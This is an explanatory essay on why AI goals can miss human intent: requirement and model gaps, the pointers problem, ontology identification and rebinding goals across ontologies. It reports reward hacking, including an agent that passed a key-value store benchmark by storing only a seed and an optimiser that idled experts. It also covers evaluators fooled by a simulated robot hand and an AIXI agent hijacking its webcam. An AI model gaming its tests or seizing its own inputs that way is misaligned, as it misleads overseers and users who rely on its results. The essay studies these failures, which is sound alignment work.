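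The wheels weren't turning fast enough to meet the spoilers' alternative condition. Leyman attributes this to aquaplaning, which the light load on the tyres made more likely. (Unlike the official investigators, Leyman also gives wheel speed as an alternative condition for the reversers.) So the assumption in the teaching example did fail at Warsaw, but on the official account it affected the spoilers and brakes. The two signs of a landing also failed for a common reason. An engineer who adds a second check to a mapping has to ask whether the same problem could defeat both checks.

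The investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The tailwind was well over the limit, the aircraft was too fast, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The braking logic and gaps in the operating manual also contributed. Leyman's calculations support a mixed explanation. Without the braking delay, and with everything else unchanged, the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just before the end of the runway. If the crew had kept to the manual's limits on speed and tailwind, the aircraft would have stopped after about 2,225 metres.

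Leyman found that the software's logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. This aircraft was 29 knots above it, while Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots in gusty weather. One could therefore argue that the software's assumptions were true of any landing the crew should have attempted, but Leyman considers the 3-knot margin above the manual's limit too small.

The word "exactly" in the requirement also combines two demands, that reverse thrust never be available in the air and that it always be available on the runway. Waiting for both shock absorbers helps meet the first demand but makes the second harder to meet. The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override, which would favor the second. A shop faces a similar choice when it decides how much evidence it needs before telling a customer that a refund is complete.

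### Intent behind the requirements, and the world behind the model

A proof of K, S ⊢ R doesn't establish that K is true or that R is what people want. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, build a framework for AI coding agents around these two possible failures. It has six parts:

| Part | Meaning | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, I | What the responsible people want, which has no authoritative written form | The right customer gets the money and keeps it |
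| Requirements, R | The written approximation of I | The refund policy |
| Real world, W | Everything that affects the system in use | Banks, closed accounts, wrong details |
| Environment model, M | The conditions assumed when checking the system | A test bank that never returns a payment |
| Implementation, P | The code and configuration | The agent and its tools |
| Evaluator, E | The procedure that accepts or rejects P | Tests that look for "completed" |

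(M here is a model of the environment, not the mapping M(a, c).) A developer or an agent holds R, M and E fixed and revises P until E(P, R, M) = pass, then deploys P.

The *requirement gap* is the difference between I and R. The paper traces it to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. For example, "put and get values" omits whether a value should survive a crash, and "prioritize VIP traffic" may mean one thing to a network team and another to a billing team. The *model gap* is the difference between M and W, as when a test replaces an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's limit on how often a program can call it. The *evaluation gap* arises when E accepts a P that violates R under conditions M already includes, so better checking can close it. A sound formal proof that P satisfies R in every case M allows eliminates the evaluation gap but doesn't affect the other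 two.

The mapping can be wrong because of an error in R or in M. If the shop's policy defines a refund as complete once the payment function accepts it, the policy does not match what customers want, and improving the test bank will not fix that. If the policy correctly requires that the customer keep the money, but the test bank never returns payments, the tests will not catch refunds that bounce.

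A *false acceptance* occurs when E accepts P although P would violate I under at least one relevant condition in W. A false acceptance may do no harm if that condition never arises. A system can also fail without a false acceptance, as when a program passes its tests and works correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory.

*Reward hacking* is one kind of false acceptance. Krentsel and colleagues use the term when the process of revising P selects behaviour that violates I because that behaviour scores better, and the higher score depends on a requirement gap or a model gap. Suppose a program passes its tests despite a bug that appears only when two operations happen at once. This is an ordinary false acceptance. It is reward hacking if an agent caused the bug by removing the locks that kept the operations apart, because the program runs faster without them, and the test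 workload never triggers the bug. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone.

By this definition, the 50 bad refunds were false acceptances but not reward hacking, because the agent gained nothing from sending money to the wrong place. They would have been reward hacking if the shop had rewarded the agent for each refund completed within a minute, and the agent had learned to stop asking customers whether their account details were current.

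Agents can also create gaps by making things up. In one of the paper's examples, an agent invents a business rule and silently drops duplicate refund requests. Nobody intended the rule, but the agent acts as though it were in R. An agent that calls a nonexistent function makes a similar mistake about M, though a test that runs the code will usually expose it.

### Two programs that passed their tests

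A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a name, the key, and returns the value when a client supplies that key. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to make such a store faster. The benchmark generated its test values by a predictable method, so the agent's program kept only the seed, a starting number, and recalculated values from it on request. Throughput rose about sixfold and every correctness test passed, but the program wasn't storing the values that clients supplied.

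The authors find both gaps here. They hadn't stated in the requirements that the store must preserve arbitrary values, and they remark that few people would think to write this down. The benchmark's values were also predictable in a way that real ones aren't. They recommend changing both the requirements and the test data.

It's less clear that the case needs both gaps. If the requirements already included "get returns whatever the client last put under that key", the trick would violate them as soon as a client stored an unpredictable value, and the model gap alone would explain why the tests missed it. If the developers had assumed arbitrary values in M and merely tested too few of them, the failure could even be called an evaluation gap. Under the paper's definition, it would then no longer be reward hacking, although the agent would have done the same thing for the same reason. The framework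 classifies failures by what people wrote down and assumed, so the classification is uncertain when they didn't state their assumptions.

The load balancer is a clearer example of a requirement gap. Some language models consist partly of many smaller networks called experts, and each piece of input goes to only a few of them. A load balancer is meant to spread the work so that no expert is overloaded. An optimiser improved its score by sending no input to some experts. The objective didn't require every expert to be in service, so testing with more realistic input wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem. Adding that condition to the requirements and the evaluator would fix this.

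A human engineer would probably have rejected both programs immediately, because engineers know what stores and load balancers are for. Agents' training data covers this too, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that developers can't count on agents to apply such knowledge when the requirements omit it. Agents also try many more versions than a person could, and each test result gives them more information about what the evaluator rewards. This helps them find both real improvements and loopholes.

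The measured rate at which agents pass a check but miss the task depends on which better check researchers use for comparison. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems from which reviewers had already removed tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of older agents in which 7.8% of the patches the benchmark counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. For 2026 models, the closest figure comes from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, in which 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Neither figure is a rate of reward hacking, because honest mistakes can get past a weak test as well as exploits.

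### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

Developers who find an omission can repair it, so it is natural to hope that enough repairs will remove the gaps altogether. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that this has happened. Their argument about the requirement gap runs as follows:

1. To certify that R matches I, someone must show that R permits all the behaviour that the responsible people would accept, and nothing else, in every relevant situation.
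2. They could do this by recording people's judgements of every situation, or by finding a substitute that predicts those judgements.
3. Nobody can record all the judgements. People can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. They also change their minds when they see results, as when a shop realises that it wants human approval for large refunds only after an agent has processed one for over $1,000. And listing every relevant situation would require a complete model of the world.
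4. Nobody can certify a substitute either. One that learns from past judgements may go wrong on new cases, and one that people write by hand would need rules for everything they know but can't state.
5. So nobody can generally certify that the requirement gap is closed.

To certify that the model gap is closed, developers would have to show that M includes every condition in W that could matter. This is a claim about what M leaves out, so reasoning within M can't establish it. Developers could test P directly in the world, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet. They could also prove P correct under a more detailed description of the world, but that description would be another M, which could also omit something that matters. The world also keeps changing, partly in response to the system itself.

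The requirement argument relies heavily on the model argument. In the third premise, unstated rules and changes of mind make people's judgements hard to record, but a full list is impossible because it would require a complete model of the world. The model argument is the stronger of the two because it assumes little more than that no one can tell from a description alone whether it is complete.

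The first premise is also stronger than many systems need. A shop may not mind if its rules forbid some acceptable refunds, as long as they permit no unacceptable ones. It could let the agent issue only refunds under $100 to the card used for the purchase, and send all other requests to staff. The shop then has far fewer situations to consider, but it still has to know that nothing unacceptable can happen in those that remain. It could be wrong about that, for example if the card has since been cancelled.

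The conclusion also doesn't imply that a gap is large, or even that one exists. A shop's requirements might match its intentions perfectly without anyone being able to prove it. The practical question is how to find and reduce the gaps that matter, and the paper proposes continually revising R, M and E using evidence from deployment.

### The 8-bit adder

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for bounded problems. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 255 and returns (x + y) mod 256, which means the sum starts again from 0 after 255. An engineer can check all 65,536 (256 × 256) possible pairs of inputs. If people want only this property, and the circuit follows fixed rules of Boolean logic, R covers everything they want and M includes every condition that matters. Both gaps are then certifiably closed. The certificate doesn't cover timing, power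 consumption, heat or faults, each of which would need its own requirements and model.

Checking every input closes only the evaluation gap. The other two close because the example stipulates what people want and what the world is like. The adder meets its requirement when it returns 44 for 200 + 100. That satisfies a chip designer who wants arithmetic that wraps around, but not a shop that uses the circuit to total a customer's refunds. The circuit, the requirement and the proof are the same for both, and only the intent differs. The adder is therefore consistent with the argument, and it suggests that an "open world" is little more than a situation where nobody has been able to fix the intent and the conditions in advance.

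The exception is still useful, because parts of an open problem can be bounded. For example, the shop can state exactly that the agent never records a refund larger than the order's price, and can prove it given assumptions about the database software, because the rule concerns only numbers in the shop's own database. Verifying those numbers can't establish who controls a bank account, because that depends on facts outside the database.

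### A learned judge in place of written rules

Perhaps the shop could train a model on thousands of past decisions by its staff and use it to assess each new refund, instead of writing down what it wants. People can judge cases more easily than they can state rules, so a model trained on their judgements might pick up what the rules leave out.

Krentsel and colleagues answer that past judgements don't determine future ones, because a model could match every recorded decision and still differ from the staff on a new case. For instance, a model trained only on the shop's 950 good refunds could just as well have learned to approve whatever is marked "completed".

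Taken alone, this answer would also be a reason not to trust a new clerk, who learns from a limited number of cases too, yet shops do trust clerks. Testing can also provide real evidence. If the shop compared the model with its staff on 1,000 new, random cases and found no disagreement, it could be 95% confident that the two disagree in less than about 0.3% of such cases. For many purposes, that would be better than a written policy.

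But the guarantee covers only cases like those in the sample, and an agent under pressure to win the judge's approval won't produce a random sample. If it can try 1,000 varied versions of its work, even an error rate of 0.3% would leave about three mistaken verdicts, and the search will favour any that are mistaken approvals. The shop's wishes may also change after training. A clerk who meets an unfamiliar case can ask the manager, who has the authority to decide what the shop wants. A learned judge could be built to refer such cases to the manager too, but then the shop is again relying on the manager's judgement for cases its past decisions didn't settle.

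Staff who see only the ledger will approve a refund that went to a stranger, so a model that predicts their verdicts perfectly will approve it too. The shop wants the model's verdict to depend on whether the buyer has the money, which the staff only infer from the ledger.

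## Pointing a system at things people infer but do not observe

The shop's staff infer from the ledger that a buyer has the money back, but they want the buyer to have it even if the ledger is wrong. The outcome they care about is therefore a latent variable in their world model. Anyone who wants an agent to aim at this outcome has to connect the staff's idea of it to something outside their heads.

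### What people value and what they see

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as highly as a similar one without the genocide. Pictures from a few other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people object only to genocides that reach the news, and so it may prefer worlds where genocides stay hidden.

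It seems obvious that the AI should satisfy the person's values and not the person's estimate of them. Suppose, though, that someone wants ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are happy wouldn't be enough. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what would count as giving this person what they want.

The argument behind both examples runs roughly as follows:

1. People value the state of the whole world, including parts they will never see, such as the happiness of strangers.
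2. Nobody can observe or work out the state of the whole world, so people's values depend partly on facts they will never learn.
3. More data of the same kind may not help, because things that look alike can differ inside. A smile may be a grimace.
4. A complete description of every particle isn't what people value either. They care about people, trees and cars, and they did so before anyone had heard of quantum fields.
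5. People, trees and cars are latent variables in a world model, and the model can be wrong about which things exist.
6. People nevertheless want these things to be a certain way in fact, so a false belief that they are that way doesn't count.

The inputs to a person's values are thus variables in that person's model of the world, but the person wants the values satisfied in the world itself. The *pointers problem* is to specify which variables in the world, or in another system's world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond.

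Many latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Wentworth points out that "tree" refers to a pattern found in many places on Earth, and that even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. "The customer has the money back" is more like "tree" than like "ghost", so the shop's main difficulty is saying what it corresponds to. Even when the correspondence is clear, people sometimes can't check whether the outcome happened. Someone who pays to have their name etched on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system may never find out whether the engraver left it off.

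### Why rankings and choices leave values open

To make the problem precise, Wentworth replaces the person with an idealised one who always maximises expected utility. This person's world model consists of variables X linked by cause and effect, and u(X) is how much they value each possible state. They choose the action A that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the value of u that they expect, according to their own model, if they do A. Most of the variables in X are latent. The person never has to calculate u itself, because choosing between two actions requires only the difference that the actions make to it. They can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger.

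This also limits what an AI can learn by watching people. If nothing a person does affects the stranger, their actions can't reveal how much they value the stranger's happiness. When their actions do have effects, their choices depend on their estimates of those effects. Suppose a shop manager values each repaid customer at 1 and each unpaid one at 0, sees only the ledger, and believes that 95% of completed rows mean a repaid customer. As long as that percentage stays the same whatever the manager does, the manager will act just like someone who cares only about the ledger and values each completed row at 0.95. The two would act differently if they could fill in rows without paying anyone.

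Even that difference disappears in the general version of the argument, which Wentworth gives in reply to a comment. If we start with any utility function over latent variables and average those variables out using the person's own beliefs, we get a utility function over only observations and actions, and it produces the same behaviour. So we can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone values the latent variables or only the evidence for them.

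An AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those, so that the rankings don't depend on which pictures it picks. This works if people have accurate world models, can describe each action in their own terms and can predict all its effects. Someone who lived before modern science might have no way to represent genetic engineering in their world model. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because people usually test a model by how well it predicts observations, but these rankings depend on how well it estimates latent variables.

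If the AI plans with the person's world model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not include the things the person values. The second problem is a case of ontology mismatch.

### When a concept refers to nothing

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher whose posts are the source of Wentworth's name for the problem, accepts this description of it. But in a comment on Wentworth's post, he objects to solving it with a general rule for matching one model to another. He argues that when a concept turns out to refer to nothing, what should happen next depends on the preferences of the person who holds it. People often find that something they valued doesn't exist as they imagined it. In his view, an AI should learn which ways of handling such cases people would endorse, which may differ from what they actually do.

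Another commenter replied that ghosts cause no trouble at all. "If ghosts exist, I want them to be happy" is a sensible preference, and even someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can hold it. Demski conceded this and offered a harder case, in which a person justifies nearly all their values as ways of making their dead ancestors happy. After learning that the ancestors are no longer around to be happy or sad, this person might:

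- give up the values that depended on the ancestors;
- keep all of them without that justification;
- keep a more abstract idea of making the ancestors happy;
- keep most of them, but change those that ancestor worship had distorted.

An AI acting for this person would need different goals in each case. Two people could agree on every fact about the ancestors and still respond differently, so the AI couldn't determine which response to adopt by improving its model of the world.

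*The Pointer Resolution Problem* gives the example of an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks a helper whether animals have souls. The helper could explain that "soul" doesn't pick out what the altruist cares about and go on to theories of welfare and moral status, but would probably lose the altruist's attention. Or the helper could just answer yes or no, based on what the altruist seems to want to know. The short answer is more useful, but the helper has to guess what concept the altruist would replace "soul" with.

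Demski applies the same reasoning to beliefs. An AI that has a person's exact utility function but believes the moon is made of blue cheese may make plans that the person has good reason to reject. From the person's point of view, the AI should also use the person's prior, meaning their starting beliefs, which it then updates on evidence. The AI could still use its own statistical methods if the person would trust them, because an AI with the person's prior would trust them too. An earlier version of Demski's idea met strong resistance because people's beliefs are often bad. The revised proposal uses the prior that people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their brains or behaviour.

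Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agrees about the prior in a review of the same post, but asks how an AI with the user's prior could do better than a user who already acts almost optimally by that prior. Kosoy suggests that the AI can make different observations and take different actions, including running programs on a powerful computer.

Wentworth replied to Demski that a general method for matching models probably exists, provided it can return an error for concepts like "ghost". This optimism rests on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. But Wentworth agreed there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors. The two therefore disagree mainly about how many of the things people value are like ghosts. In the case of refunds, probably few of the things people value are like this.

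Demski's answer also needs a pointer, because what a person would endorse on reflection is itself a latent variable. Demski's later post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, discusses "compressed pointers", which could give an AI the abstract goal of cooperating with people even if it knew very little about them. Engineers would then have to specify one thing instead of thousands, but a mistake in it could affect everything the AI learned afterwards.

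One of Wentworth's commenters argued that people could say what they mean in English, because an advanced AI will understand it well enough for a sentence to pick out the right variable in its model. A comment on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that a language model doesn't have to share people's ontology as long as it can predict what they mean, which its training teaches it to do. Wentworth answered that the AI must also act on that meaning. If its training rewards it for getting someone to press a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design, the AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects they won't notice in time.

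The commenter preferred to call this second difficulty a problem of motivation. As Wentworth uses the term, it is part of the pointers problem, because people need some way to refer to the right variable in the feedback or instructions that shape the AI, and they don't get one just because the variable exists somewhere inside the AI.

### Making diamonds with unlimited computing power

The problems so far arise because people's concepts may be vague or refer to nothing. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks what problems remain if people want something they can define exactly. The task is to write a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer.

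The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program's score is the total time that atoms spend in this condition, measured along each atom's path through space and time. An early version of the definition specified three other atoms instead of four, so an agent following it would have made graphite. It was corrected after a reader queried it.

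Nobody knows how to write the program. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that the complexity of human values isn't the only reason it's hard to give an AI the right goal, since the program's goal is simple. Some of the remaining difficulties come from the program having to reason about itself or other agents. An easier version of the task removes these too, and Yudkowsky thinks the main problem left is then ontology identification, which here means finding diamond in the agent's world model.

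*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the website Arbital, distinguishes two obstacles to pointing an agent at diamond. The first is an *unknown substrate*, where people don't know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but something undiscovered may underlie quarks. An agent that learns of new physics then also faces the problem of rebinding. The second is an *unknown representation*, where people may know exactly what diamond is but not how the agent's model represents it.

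The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could predict its sensory inputs and rewards from its actions, gives the most weight to short programs that have predicted well, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

Arbital discusses a hypothetical attempt to make AIXI maximise diamonds instead of rewards. Engineers can interpret the output of one of its predicting programs, because the output is a forecast of the bits that will arrive from, say, a webcam. They can't interpret the rest of the program, because even if it contains a model of the world that is accurate down to individual atoms, it could store that model in any format.

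A program could predict the webcam's images without modelling the world directly, by simulating another universe in which a highly intelligent civilisation has taken on the task of predicting them. To count the diamonds, a rule would have to find that civilisation in the program, decode its thoughts and look for a concept resembling diamond. Even then, it would work only if someone there had worked out the number. Arbital concludes that there is no general rule for deriving statements about diamonds from arbitrary predicting programs.

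The engineers can still give AIXI a goal about its inputs, such as receiving pictures of diamonds. But then AIXI could succeed by taking control of the webcam and feeding itself those pictures. The shop made a similar mistake when it used "completed" as the goal, because the agent's data includes the status but not the customer's money.

### Ways to find diamond in a model

Engineers could avoid some of this by restricting the agent to models whose parts they can partly interpret. Arbital suggests networks of variables that influence one another over time. These can represent a huge range of environments and, unlike arbitrary programs, let engineers ask what causes a given observation. With luck, the simplest network that predicts well will already have a numbered category that corresponds to diamond. But the best network might work by simulating some other program, and the engineers would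 then face the original problem again.

Even if the agent's model happens to contain the right category, engineers still have to find it. They could search by description for things that have six parts of each of three kinds and are bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. They could repeat the search whenever the agent changed its model, so they wouldn't need to know the category's number. But they would need to guess how the model represents carbon. A practical agent would model an aeroplane in terms of wings rather than atoms, and would probably think about diamonds without atoms most of the time too. Arbital knew of no formal account of how an agent could reason with several such levels at once. The description can also be wrong. This one requires six neutrons, so it misses carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon and counts as carbon by Yudkowsky's definition.

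Alternatively, engineers could show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and define "diamond" as whatever causes the pictures. But the light, the camera and the pressure that formed the stone also cause the picture. Varying the lighting and the camera would rule out some of these, but any cause common to all the pictures would remain. If people labelled some convincing pieces of glass as diamonds, the definition that best fits the labels might be "things that people take for diamonds". The shop would have the same problem if it defined "repaid" as the cause of its 950 good refunds, because the agent's calls to the payment function also caused all 950.

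Another objection, which Arbital attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, applies to very advanced agents. Such an agent might reason that a distant superintelligence is simulating many copies of it and showing them the same pictures it sees. If the agent can't tell whether it is one of the copies, the most probable cause of its pictures could be whatever the superintelligence chose.

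When several categories fit, the agent could ask its programmers which one they mean. Arbital objects that the agent then has to locate the programmers in its model, which may be as hard as locating diamond. If engineers define the programmers as whoever types at a certain keyboard, the agent's goal is again about its inputs. The programmers also have to understand the question. They can't give a useful answer if the agent shows them pictures in which diamond and glass look the same, just as the person ranking worlds couldn't object to a genocide that the pictures didn't show.

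One commenter on Arbital's article argued that the problem arises only because diamond was chosen as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which, according to the commenter, everyone agrees won't work for real goals. The commenter argued that an agent that learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could use the same learning process again under a new theory of physics, and added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made the same objection.

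The objection seems right about hand-written definitions, and nobody builds today's agents by searching AIXI's programs for carbon. But a learned concept depends on the examples it came from, so we still have to ask what caused the pictures. The commenter also thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

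Many AI systems learn from evaluators' judgements of their behaviour, but evaluators may be mistaken about what a system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early experiment with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learning system had known that they believed the hand was grasping the ball, it could have concluded that they liked grasping.

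The proposal describes events by *features*, which are the high-level properties that a person cares about. It uses three quantities:

- λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature is really present in a course of events ξ.
- ε(o) lists how strongly the person believes each feature to be present after making the observation o.
- R lists how much the person likes each feature.

The real value of ξ is G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R, where the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding the results. Lang and Forré call the function λ the person's ontology. The person's feedback is ε(o) · R, so it depends on their beliefs.

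In their simplest example, a child called Alice gives scores to four stories. The learner knows what Alice believes about each story but not what she likes:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations with two unknowns, which imply that Alice values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story, provided these are the only features she cares about and their values add up in this way.

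Feedback leaves values ambiguous when two different versions of R would produce the same scores. Let D be the difference between them, so that ε(o) · D = 0 for every observation o. The ambiguity is the set of all the resulting differences in real value, λ(ξ) · D. It vanishes if every D that leaves the feedback unchanged also leaves the value of every possible course of events unchanged. This holds if each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o). If the learner knows nothing about R in advance, this condition is also necessary.

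Prior knowledge can replace some feedback. Without story 3, the learner can't work out from Alice's scores how she feels about scariness. If it already knows that children like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, the other three stories are enough.

Lang and Forré also describe a reviewer who judges four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The reviewer doesn't believe any of the four has a flaw, so a rule that rewards security flaws fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw the reviewer does notice removes the ambiguity. The learner can then work out the right value for the code with the missed flaw, even though the reviewer scored it wrongly.

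The same calculation works for refunds. Suppose order 18's refund went to a stranger, but staff score orders 17 and 18 at 10 each because the ledger leads them to believe that both buyers were repaid. A learner that has data on where the money went, but doesn't model what the staff believed, will infer that paying a stranger is also worth 10. A learner with a correct belief model will attribute both scores to repaying the buyer and treat the value of paying a stranger as unknown. If the staff later discover one payment to a stranger and score it −50, this learner can revise order 18 to −50 as well.

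The evaluators therefore don't have to notice every bad outcome, but they do have to notice each kind sometimes. This could also help with the hidden genocide. If the AI can identify that the person ranked some worlds low because they believed a genocide was taking place, it can apply the low ranking to worlds where one is taking place but the pictures don't show it.

It helps less with ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, their happiness has strength 0 in λ(ξ) for every course of events, so it drops out of G regardless of how the person feels about it. Dropping it is one possible response to a concept that turns out to refer to nothing, but whoever writes the model has made that choice for the person.

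The calculations so far assume that the learner knows λ and ε, and the source of this knowledge matters. A model with "goodness" as its only feature can always fit the feedback, as Lang and Forré point out, but building it requires already knowing what the person values. In practice, nobody even has a full list of a person's features.

Their suggestion is to use another set of features, such as the activity of the units inside a large AI model, and translate. Let λ̂(ξ) be the strengths of these features. A *linear ontology translation* is a matrix Ψ that converts them into the person's features:

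Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ.

The substitute model also needs its own version of the person's beliefs, ε̂(o), which the same matrix must translate so that Ψ ε̂(o) = ε(o). If such a matrix exists and the substitute model has no ambiguity, the learner can recover the person's values from feedback without knowing the person's features or Ψ. The learner finds the weights on the AI's features that reproduce the evaluator's scores, then applies the same weights to λ̂(ξ).

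Linear methods have found human concepts in the internal activity of language models, which gives some support to the first equation. The second is harder to satisfy, because ε̂ has to reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. If evaluators go wrong only because they lack information, engineers can show the AI model only what the evaluators saw. For evaluators who also fail to understand what they see, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They acknowledge that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal features. An earlier version might also make different mistakes than a person would.

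They call the proposal preliminary and haven't tested it. The guarantee also fails for typical AI models when evaluators compare two outputs instead of giving exact scores, as they usually do.

The translation also has to be exact, so the AI model must represent everything the person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore assume a very capable model. For example, if the person cares whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the model's features have to contain the answer. A system that can work out the answer after a long time may not represent it when it first reads the question.

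For refunds, more reasoning may not help. In the theory, the input to λ̂ is the whole course of events, while a real model's input is a record of those events. If orders 17 and 18 have matching records, the model's features will be the same for both, and no matrix can translate those features into "repaid" for one order and "not repaid" for the other.

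## Carrying a goal over when the model of the world changes

Suppose engineers find an exact translation from a system's features into "the buyer has the money back". That translation fits only the system's current features. If the system learns more and reorganises its world model, those features may change or disappear, and a goal defined by them may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent's goal is defined in its old ontology, but its beliefs now use a new one, so it can't plan until the goal is translated.

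De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent starts with classical physics, which explains temperature by the movement of atoms. When it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. *Rebinding* means redefining the goal's terms so that the goal applies to the new ontology.

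An agent whose goal concerns only its own inputs avoids the crisis, because its inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution for much the same reason that a diamond maximizer should aim for diamonds rather than pictures of them.

Some changes of ontology are harder to deal with than others. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers many different problems. Some come from a change in the level of detail and others from a change in the physical or social context. When the level of detail changes, an old concept may reduce neatly to a new one, it may turn out to fit several different things, or the old and new descriptions may have no common measure.

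### An agent that knows only atoms

A hypothetical diamond maximizer has designers who understand chemistry but have never heard of atomic nuclei. It can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. Its models label each carbon atom as type 6 and list the atoms bound to it, and its goal is to maximize the number of type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, so it looks for the simplest world of indivisible atoms that would produce the same results. That might be a world in which an enormous computer simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamonds in the world outside this computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do to our world.

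Letting the agent believe in nuclei doesn't help if its goal stays the same. Let p be the probability it gives to worlds of indivisible atoms, and let D(a) be the amount of diamond it expects in those worlds if it takes action a. The other worlds contain no type-6 atoms, so they score 0 whatever the agent does. Its expected utility is

EU(a) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × D(a).

Even if p is one in a trillion, it multiplies every action's score equally, so it doesn't change which action scores highest. The agent therefore chooses as if the worlds it considers almost impossible were the only ones. Giving all nuclear worlds the same utility affects its choices in the same way as giving them zero probability.

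A person who wanted diamonds would probably decide that a carbon atom had always been a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and would keep pursuing diamonds. The hard part is writing a rule that does this for discoveries the designers can't foresee. A practical agent might need the rule long before it discovered any new physics, because it could replace its representation of diamonds with a more efficient one.

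### Translating a utility function

De Blanc works with models small enough that a programmer could understand them and assign utilities by hand. Before the agent was switched on, the programmer would assign utilities in one model, and a procedure would translate them to every other model the agent might adopt. For simplicity, he considers one old model, O₀, and one new model, O₁.

The old and new models are both *finite-state models*. In each, the world is always in one of a fixed number of states, which the agent doesn't observe. When the agent acts, the world moves to a next state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. Both steps can involve chance. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models because they belong to the agent's body, not its beliefs.

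Two kinds of matrix describe each model. For each action x, the matrix T(x) has a column for every state, containing the probabilities of the possible next states. The matrix A also has a column for every state, containing the probabilities of the possible readings in that state. Subscripts 0 and 1 indicate the old and new models.

The translation is a matrix φ that converts each new state into a probability distribution over old states. (It has nothing to do with the formulas called φ in a refinement mapping.) If φ(r, s) is the probability that φ gives to the old state r when the new state is s, the new utility is

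U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r, s) U₀(r).

This is the old utility function composed with φ, so the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it might correspond to.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' labels. If the models have the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, φ should come close to matching them. To measure how closely φ matches them, he introduces a second matrix, φ⁻¹, which converts old states into new ones but doesn't have to be a true inverse.

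We should then be able to use either model to approximate the other's predictions. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply the action there and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. This condition is a numerical analogue of bisimulation. The two models should also give similar readings for corresponding states, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

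The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one column with true probabilities p and approximate probabilities q, it is Σ p log(p/q), and D(P‖Q) adds up the results for all the columns. It is 0 when the matrices are identical, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P says is likely. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁(x) ‖ φ⁻¹T₀(x)φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀(x) ‖ φT₁(x)φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

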